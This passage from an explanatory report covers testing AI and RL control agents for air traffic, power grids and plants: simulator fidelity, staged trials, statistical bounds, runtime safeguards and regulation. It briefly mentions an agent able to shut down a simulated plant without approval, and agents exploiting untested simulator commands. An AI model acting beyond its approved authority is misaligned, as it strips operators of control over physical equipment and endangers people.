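Falcon uses an optimiser to search for efficient flight paths, and Hawk follows rules based on expert interviews, so neither learned its behaviour by RL. The project has also developed an RL agent, but Carvell and colleagues do not report an exam for it.

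The safety grades also bear on fidelity. Assessors quoted by Carvell and colleagues noted that both Falcon and Hawk had kept aircraft the required distance apart, but marked the agents down because some clearances were safe only if everything went as predicted. Trainees learn to give clearances that stay safe if the pilot responds late or the wind changes. If simulated pilots always responded promptly, an agent trained by RL would never be penalised for relying on a prompt response, so it would have no incentive to learn to allow for a late one.

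### The shadow trial planned for 2026

The project's next big test was to be a trial on live traffic, which Karp and Iannotta described in the magazine *Aerospace America*. An agent would receive real-time data from the operations room and send instructions to digital aircraft in the twin, and researchers would compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty. Data would only flow out of the operations room, through firewalls to servers and then to a commercial cloud, with "no way in", according to Cannon.

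This arrangement protects live traffic from the agent but, as in any shadow-mode test, the responses to its clearances would come from a simulation.

In a preparatory trial on recorded traffic, an agent controlled the sector between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London while human controllers managed the one above it. The Turing Institute called the results promising. Controllers pointed out unrealistic details, such as a sector with the wrong shape, which the developers could correct.

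No result of the live trial appears to be public as of early December 2026. Keane and colleagues report that the project had recently gained access to the live data and was still developing the twin's ability to handle them. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (March 2026) does not mention a trial. Procter and Rouncefield wrote in *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (November 2026), a study from the same project, that the details of how agents may be deployed "remain unspecified". The trial may be late, still running or unpublished. The CANSO interview uses the words "live trial" for the trainee exam, which took place in a simulator.

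### A faithful simulator with a badly designed task

Researchers in cyber defence face a similar choice when they train agents to protect computer networks by scanning machines, isolating them or restoring them after an attack. They can copy the network almost exactly because its parts are software. In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (April 2026), Hicks, Bates and colleagues published advice from a workshop of 25 experts in universities, companies and government. They conclude that high fidelity helps an agent transfer but is not sufficient.

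The sim-to-real gap can be divided into a virtualisation gap and a modelling gap. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network and the real one, including its users and attackers. The modelling gap arises when designers turn the network into a reinforcement learning task, with observations, actions, time steps and rewards. Better virtual machines reduce only the virtualisation gap.

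If an agent trains on an exact copy of a company's network and its input shows whether each machine has been compromised, it will learn to rely on that information, which no real monitoring tool can supply. The workshop's participants called such inputs "magic" observations. Bluebird avoids one by hiding the true wind from the agent. A grid agent would receive one if it read exact flows from inside a training simulator instead of the state estimator's output.

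Time is another source of the modelling gap. Many cyber-defence environments let the attacker, the users and the defender take turns, and treat every action as taking the same amount of time. In a real network, they all act at once, and restoring a server takes longer than blocking an address. Hicks and colleagues recommend representing how long actions take, how they overlap, and how long their effects take to appear. This recommendation also applies to control rooms, where an alarm can arrive while a breaker is still moving.

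Hicks and colleagues advise starting with a small version of the problem and confirming that a simulator's observations, feasible actions and their effects match those of real or emulated systems. They are wary of custom simulators of middling fidelity, which can add complexity without matching the real system. The tool NASimEmu has a simulator and an emulator with the same interface, so researchers can run the same agent in both.

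The paper's most relevant example comes from a programme of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which produced environments ranging from an abstract simulator to one that runs on virtual machines and physical hardware. One aim was to move an agent from a simulator called PrimAITE to the most faithful environment, PalisAIDE. The transfer had some success but took a great deal of engineering. The rest of the workshop's advice is mainly expert judgement, and the paper does not measure how much each kind of mismatch reduces performance.

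### Simulators built for people

Nuclear operators have trained on detailed copies of their control rooms for decades. The American standard for these simulators, ANSI/ANS-3.5, covers the panels and controls, the range of normal and emergency operation, and the simulator's response. The simulator must run in real time. During a malfunction, the displayed values must change in the direction engineers expect of the real plant and must not violate physical laws. The simulator must raise an alarm or start an automatic action when, and only when, the plant would. The standard judges many remaining differences by whether they detract from training.

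Instructors used similar logic to choose Bluebird's limits for the college exercises, asking which errors would change the problem a trainee has to solve. Both approaches work for people because trainees bring other knowledge to the simulator. An operator who has worked in the plant knows that a certain pump starts slowly and, if the simulated one starts at once, will ask the instructor about it. A policy trained only in the simulator has no other source of information, so its plans will depend on the pump starting at once.

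People also make less use of small numerical differences than agents do. Bluebird's horizontal limit of 2.5 nautical miles is half the required separation, so if the twin misplaced two aircraft by that much in opposite directions, the distance between them would be wrong by five miles. A trainee who has learned to leave ample room would probably handle the exercise the same way despite such errors. An optimising agent might plan to leave only 5.1 miles, and an error of 0.2 miles would turn that legal plan into a loss of separation. The average horizontal errors in the three exam exercises were 0.17 to 0.26 miles.

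An agent also tries far more combinations of commands than a trainee does, so it is much more likely to find and exploit one that the simulator's builders never tested.

People and agents also rely on different parts of the interface. A simulator for people must reproduce the position of a switch on a panel and the colour and sound of an alarm. An agent connected through a data link instead needs correct timestamps, quality marks and reasons for refusal. Trainees may never see these and instructors may never have checked them, so a simulator can meet the nuclear standard and still lack something an agent depends on.

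NATS (2026) reports that BLADE, a platform derived from Bluebird, helped to assess applicants for controller training in autumn 2025. This is evidence that the technology is useful for selecting recruits, which requires a fair and realistic task, but it does not show that an agent trained in the twin would transfer to live traffic.

### Finding the requirement by degrading the interface

Engineers can measure how much interface fidelity one agent needs for one task, though no general rule gives the right level for every agent. They start with the most faithful simulator they have, make one feature of the interface worse, and measure how much performance falls. They repeat this with larger changes until the loss becomes unacceptable, then set the requirement at the lowest fidelity at which the loss was still acceptable.

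The test has two versions. The quick one degrades the interface only after the policy has been trained, as Tjhay and colleagues did when they corrupted a grid agent's data. This shows which features the policy relies on. The slower version trains a new policy on each simplified interface and tests all of them in the faithful simulator. Only this version measures how much a simplification in the training simulator reduces performance. The results can differ because a policy may fail when a delay is added after training, yet cope well if it trains with one. Engineers can use the quick test to choose which features to examine with the slower one.

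Engineers need enough test episodes to distinguish a real loss in performance from chance. Suppose one policy clears 90% of overloads and another clears 88%. To measure this difference to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, each policy needs about 7,500 independent episodes. At fifteen minutes per episode, that takes 78 days per policy on a real-time simulator. Testing both policies on the same scenarios reduces the number. If only the first policy succeeds in 3% of scenarios and only the second in 1%, about 1,500 shared scenarios are enough, which takes 16 days per policy. Measuring rare harm requires many more episodes, or a selection of scenarios in which it is likely. Engineers should also train several policies for each interface, because two training runs with identical settings can produce different results.

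All the numbers in the following table are invented for illustration. In the faithful simulator, measurements reach a grid agent 30 seconds late, and the control system rejects 4% of commands, returning a reason each time. The company will accept a drop of up to two percentage points in the share of overloads cleared, and up to four episodes per thousand in which the agent makes an overload worse.

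| Interface during training | Overloads cleared in the faithful simulator | Loss (points) | Episodes made worse, per 1,000 | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 90.0% | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Delay of 20 seconds | 89.7% | 0.3 | 2 | Yes |
| Delay of 10 seconds | 88.6% | 1.4 | 4 | Yes |
| No delay | 84.1% | 5.9 | 9 | No |
| Refusals half as frequent, with reasons | 89.8% | 0.2 | 2 | Yes |
| Refusals at the live rate, without reasons | 89.1% | 0.9 | 7 | No |
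| No refusals | 86.0% | 4.0 | 12 | No |
| Line flows rounded to 5 MW | 89.8% | 0.2 | 2 | Yes |
| Line flows rounded to 20 MW | 87.3% | 2.7 | 5 | No |
| No alarm list | 90.0% | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| 10-second delay, half the refusals, 5 MW rounding and no alarm list | 86.9% | 3.1 | 8 | No |

In this example, the training simulator needs a delay of at least 10 seconds, but it does not have to match the live delay exactly. It can leave out the alarm list, which this agent does not use. It must include reasons for refusals, because without them the agent makes more overloads worse, even though leaving them out lowers the average score by less than one point.

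The last row tests the permitted simplifications together. Their separate losses add up to 1.8 points, but the combined loss is 3.1. This may be because an agent trained with too short a delay mistakes a late confirmation for a refusal and sends the command again. The company could raise the simulated delay to 20 seconds and repeat the combined test. It would have to repeat the tests for a different agent, since a language model that reads the alarm list might fail without that list.

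## Testing an agent in stages before it controls equipment

Even a simulator that meets its fidelity requirement only approximates the real system, and Viebahn and colleagues point out that nobody can take a whole power grid out of service to test an agent on it. Companies therefore connect an agent in stages. It works first on recordings, then on live data, then through an operator, and only later sends commands itself. The team should freeze the agent's policy at the start and write down which results will keep it from moving to the next stage, because people easily explain away a bad result after months of work.

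### Replay of recorded data

In a replay test, engineers feed recorded control-room data through the agent's real interface code at the original pace and log its decisions. They can repeat a day as often as they like and choose days with known incidents. Replay exposes reversed signs, missing values and decisions that take too long. Yokogawa checked the Yokkaichi policy on past operating data in a similar way.

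Tests that replay archived data can give misleading results. If the archive files each reading under the time of measurement, the replay gives the agent data ten seconds before the operators received it. The archive may also hold values that somebody corrected afterwards, so the agent gets cleaner data than it will receive live. To avoid both problems, the company has to store the original values and their arrival times.

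Replay can show that an agent isn't ready for live data, but it can't show whether the agent's actions work, because nothing in a recording responds to them. Engineers should not move on to live data if the agent crashes on any recorded input, misses its decision window, or proposes an action that the control system would have refused. The same applies if two replays of the same day give different decisions and nobody can explain why.

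### Shadow mode

In shadow mode the agent receives live data, including the delays and dropouts that an archive may have lost. Engineers can save exactly what it received and replay it later. If the agent's decisions in the replay differ from its live decisions, the live connection affects it in some way that the replay does not reproduce.

The central weakness is that the next state reflects the operator's choice, not the agent's. This can hide the benefit of combining several changes, as a case from TenneT shows. Viebahn and colleagues simulated a day of large overloads in a region with seven controllable substations. A greedy controller, which picked the best single change at each moment, reduced the overloads but could not remove them. An RL agent removed them all by reconfiguring two or three substations, and no single reconfiguration would have been enough.

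Suppose this RL agent runs in shadow mode and proposes one change at a time. If the operators don't make the first change, the next data will show the substation in its old configuration, and the agent may propose the same change again. The log would then never include the agent's second change, and it might look the same as the log for the greedy controller, which would have failed.

Small disagreements also add up. If the agent disagrees with the operators on 2% of decisions, the first disagreement comes after 50 decisions on average, or about four hours at five-minute steps. The chance that it would agree with them on all 288 decisions in a day is $0.98^{288}$, or 0.3%. Most of the data from a long shadow trial therefore describe grid states that the agent's own decisions would not have produced.

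A policy whose input includes its own recent actions is also harder to test while operators control the equipment. If the input records the agent's proposals, the policy will allow for corrections that nobody sent. Recording the operators' actions instead keeps the input accurate, but the policy might never have chosen those actions itself.

Engineers can measure the real effect of an action the agent proposed when the operator happens to take the same action. Long runs of matches are rare. If the operator matches the agent 30% of the time, independently at each step, five matches in a row occur in 0.2% of cases. Engineers can also start a simulator from the live state and let the agent continue from there, but then they are relying on the simulator again.

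Shadow mode therefore tests data, timing and first decisions. The agent should not move to the next stage if it decides late, if a separate calculation shows that a proposal breaks a limit, or if its live and replayed decisions differ without explanation. A high rate of agreement with the operators is weak grounds for moving on, because an agent can agree with them on every quiet day and still fail when conditions are difficult.

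### Advisory mode

Advisory mode is the first stage in which the agent's decisions can affect the equipment. Engineers can now compare an action's predicted and measured effects and see which commands the control system refuses. They also learn whether operators understand the recommendations. Viebahn and colleagues distinguish explanations that operators need before an action, especially an unexpected one, from explanations of actions that later proved inappropriate.

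When operators screen an agent's recommendations, the results can understate how often the agent would do harm on its own. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 would do harm, and the operators reject 18 of those 20 and accept everything else. Only 2 of the 982 actions carried out do harm, or 0.2%, but without the operators the rate would be 2%. Engineers therefore have to examine the rejected recommendations too, usually in a simulator, before they consider closed-loop control.

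Waiting for approval also slows the agent. If an operator needs three minutes to check each recommendation, the agent never runs at closed-loop speed during this stage and rarely takes several actions in quick succession.

The trial should stop if an operator accepts a harmful recommendation or if a measured response falls well outside the predicted range. If operators accept deliberately bad recommendations in the training simulator, the company cannot count their approval as a safeguard.

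### Closed loop within narrow limits

At this stage, the agent has to respond for the first time to the results of its own earlier actions on real equipment. Engineers usually start by letting it make small changes to one or two devices when an experienced operator is free to watch. They can see whether the agent overreacts to delays, works against a local control loop or repeats a command that has not yet taken effect.

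Narrow limits can hide an unstable policy. In the earlier example, the reactor controller with two steps of delay produced temperature swings that kept growing. If engineers cap each correction at one degree, the temperature instead swings between two degrees too hot and two degrees too cold. It may never leave the permitted range, even though the same policy would fail if allowed larger corrections. Engineers should therefore look for regular oscillation and count how often the agent reaches its limits.

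Operators can measure the agent's benefit by choosing at random each morning whether it or the existing controller will run that day. Differences in weather or raw materials then tend to even out between the two, unlike in a comparison of this year with last year. Operators may need to leave out the first hour of each day, because the previous day's controller still affects the plant.

Engineers should return control to the existing system if the agent contributes to a safety function trip, an oscillation grows, or the operator cannot manage a handover comfortably. They should find the cause before resuming, even if the average results are good.

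### Wider authority

A company can widen an agent's authority by adding devices, allowing larger changes, or letting it run at night or during disturbances. Each step takes the agent into conditions the earlier trial did not cover, so it makes sense to take these steps one at a time, broadly as Aramco and Yokogawa did in three phases at Fadhili. Long operation can reveal seasonal problems and slow wear, but it may not include a serious emergency or the arrival of other agents on neighbouring grids.

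An agent should also lose authority when the evidence supporting it no longer applies. After a drift alarm, a substation rebuild or a software update, engineers can return the agent to advisory or shadow mode while they test it. A retrained policy should start again at the replay stage, although it may pass through the stages faster than the first one did.

### How much a trouble-free trial proves

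If an agent fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The first closed-loop run at Yokkaichi lasted 35 days, or 840 hours. Even if the agent never failed in that time, the run rules out only failure rates above one in 280 hours, or about one every twelve days. An agent that fails once in 500 hours would have a 19% chance of completing such a run without a failure.

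One failure raises the bound from about $3/n$ to about $4.74/n$.

| Length of trial | Rates excluded if nothing fails | Rates excluded after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 840 hours | Above one in 280 hours | Above one in 177 hours |
| 1 year | Above one in 4 months | Above one in 2.5 months |
| 3 years | Above one a year | Above one in 7.6 months |
| 30 years | Above one in 10 years | Above one in 6.3 years |

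Showing that an agent fails less than once a year thus takes about three failure-free years with the same policy. A company that retrains every five months, the best interval in the earlier cost example, never runs any one version for that long. It can argue that successive versions are similar, but that is an engineering judgement that the formula does not support.

Counting decisions instead of hours gives the same bound. At twelve decisions an hour, 840 hours contain 10,080 decisions, and a bound of 3 failures in 10,080 decisions equals one failure in 280 hours.

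The hours are not independent either. If the agent fails only in certain weather, and that weather lasts all day, 35 days provide only 35 trials, however many decisions the agent makes each day. A test with no failures then rules out only that such weather occurs on more than about 8% of days. If the danger comes from summer heat, 35 winter days provide no evidence about it.

Emergency performance is harder to test than routine performance because emergencies are rare. If a grid has four serious disturbances a year, a 35-day trial has a 68% chance of containing none, so an agent that fails in every emergency would probably still finish with a perfect record. To show that the agent fails in fewer than one emergency in ten, engineers would need to see it handle about 30 without a failure, which would take more than seven years.

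Simulated stress tests can supply the emergencies, but only as far as engineers trust the simulator. If $\delta$ is the share of emergencies that the simulator misrepresents badly enough to change the outcome, and the simulated emergencies have the same mix as the real ones, then

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + \delta.$$

An agent that survives 3,000 simulated emergencies has an upper bound of 0.1% on $p_{\text{sim}}$. Suppose engineers have also compared the simulator with 60 recorded emergencies and found no serious discrepancy. By the same rule, $\delta$ could still be 5%, so the real failure rate could be 5.1%. Simulating 30,000 emergencies would lower this total only to 5.01%, while comparing the simulator with 60 more recorded ones would lower it to 2.6%. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so the two together hold with at least 90%. The real failure rate could be higher still,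 because the recorded emergencies show how the grid responded to operators, and the agent might act differently.

An imperfect simulator is more useful for rejecting an agent than for approving one. Viebahn and colleagues reported in 2022 that the best agents in the Grid2Op competitions still failed more than 30% of test scenarios. Simulator error could not plausibly explain enough of those failures to make such an agent fit for an emergency. They also argue against judging an agent by one average score, and describe conditional value at risk as an alternative. This measure averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%, so an agent that usually saves a little money but occasionally causes a blackout would score badly.

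### Safeguards while the agent runs

No practical trial can rule out rare failures, so the control room needs safeguards that operate during each decision. Any one safeguard protects against only some of the transfer failures described earlier.

| Safeguard | Transfer failures it catches | Transfer failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the size and speed of setpoint changes | Wrong units, wild outputs in unfamiliar conditions | A reversed sign or a wrong value within the limits; many small steps in the wrong direction |
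| Independent check of each action | Overloads and forbidden combinations that the agent overlooked | Errors in data or models that the check shares with the agent; harm that builds up over several actions |
| Fallback to the existing controller | A crashed or late agent; oscillation and wrong physics, if they show in the measurements | Problems that look normal; states from which the existing controller cannot recover |
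| Handover to an operator | Unusual situations, conflicts with maintenance or local practice | Events faster than a person can follow; problems that no screen shows |

Limits need to cover the total change as well as each step. If an agent acts every five minutes, a cap of one degree per decision still allows it to raise a reactor's setpoint by twelve degrees in an hour. The software in Alhazmi's tests had a similar weakness because it checked each action separately.

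A check isn't fully independent of the agent if both rely on the same data. If SCADA shows a breaker as closed when it is open, the agent and a power-flow check that uses the same state estimate will both be wrong. A second copy of the same model would not reveal the error, but a separate measurement, such as the current through the breaker, could.

False alarms limit how strict a check can be. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the check catches 99% of harmful actions but rejects 1% of good ones. In 1,000 actions, it will reject about ten good ones and one harmful one. If a person reviews every rejection, about ten out of eleven reviews will find nothing wrong, and the reviewer may stop looking carefully.

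The system has to fall back to the existing controller while that controller can still recover. Suppose a reactor must stay below 180 degrees and a faulty agent heats it by two degrees a minute. The monitoring software takes one minute to detect the fault, and the existing controller takes another three to stop the rise. The temperature climbs eight degrees in that time, so the software has to start responding below 172 degrees. A trigger at 178 degrees would be too late, even though it is under the limit.

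Switching from the agent back to the existing controller can disturb the plant. If the existing controller has an integral term that keeps running while the agent has control, that term may build up a large correction, and the valve will jump when the controller takes over. Engineers prevent this by making the idle controller follow the actual valve position, so that its first command matches that position. On a grid, the agent may also leave a topology that the old procedures never use, so someone has to check in advance that operators can work from it.

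An operator who takes over needs to know what the agent was trying to do, which commands have finished and which are still pending. The software should cancel queued commands and release any switch that the agent has reserved. It also has to hand over control early enough for the operator to respond, because someone who has spent hours on other tasks may need several minutes to understand the situation, which is too long for some faults.

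The rate of harm is the agent's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that the safeguards miss. If the agent fails once in 280 hours and the safeguards miss one failure in ten, harm occurs about once in 2,800 hours, or every four months of continuous operation. To keep harm below once a year, the safeguards must miss no more than about one failure in 31. This calculation assumes that the safeguards catch the agent's worst mistakes as reliably as the rest, which is doubtful when the agent and the safeguards depend on the same data. A trial report should therefore count every intervention as a failure of the agent, even if it prevented any damage.

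### Official rules and guidance

The most specific official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, dated 3 December 2025. The US agency CISA published it with cyber-security agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. "Operational technology" means the systems that monitor and control physical equipment, including SCADA and DCS.

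CISA recommends an order of testing similar to the one above. Operators should start on dedicated test systems, where low fidelity allows faster rounds of testing, and then move to more realistic ones, including hardware in the loop. The AI should go into production for further tests only after sufficient testing on these systems. CISA does not define "sufficient" or say how realistic the test systems must be. The document includes an example of an AI system that predicts generator failures, but the numerical targets in it are for results such as 25% less downtime.

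The guidance advises companies to set thresholds at which control returns to systems without AI, and to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop. It warns that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice, and that staff may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. Staff therefore need regular practice if manual control is the fallback. The guidance also advises sending data out of the control network without giving the AI permanent access back in, which suits shadow mode, and logging the AI under its own identity, which would solve the problem of commands that appear to come from an operator.

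The agencies say that language models in particular almost certainly should not make safety decisions in such environments. Alhazmi's agent could shut down a simulated plant without approval. Connecting it to a real plant would go well beyond what they advise, although their guidance is voluntary.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main requirements for critical infrastructure do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed the timetable. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the obligations for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. A system already in service before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly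 after that date. It is unclear whether retraining an agent on a corrected simulator would count as such a change.

Many control-room agents may fall outside the high-risk class, which the European Commission describes as covering AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. In May 2026 the Commission issued draft guidance on the boundary, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, reads the draft as excluding systems that do not themselves perform a direct protective function. On that reading, an agent that adjusts voltages to reduce energy losses would probably be outside the class, while one that disconnects customers to stop a blackout from spreading would probably be inside. An agent that relieves overloaded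 lines is harder to place because it both saves money and protects equipment. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version of the guidelines as of early December 2026.

For systems in this class, the Act requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they set in advance and to make the system resilient to errors and faults. It does not specify how closely a simulator must match the live system. Technical standards could add such a requirement later, but their delay was one reason for the postponement.

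In its guidance for aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes AI that assists people, AI that works in a team with them, and AI that acts largely unsupervised. Keane and colleagues place Project Bluebird's agents between the second and third levels, and they expect regulators to set requirements for each application separately.

In August, the research institute EPRI (2026) announced SAFERai.power, an industry project to assess AI before deployment. The North American grid-reliability organisation NERC is taking part. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists the grid operators PJM and MISO among the other founding members. The planned outputs are a risk framework with levels of autonomy, templates for the evidence that suppliers and utilities should provide, and an open-source assessment tool. The announcement includes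 no fidelity threshold, but the evidence templates would be a natural place to ask which simulator an agent trained on and how the simulator's builders compared it with the live system.
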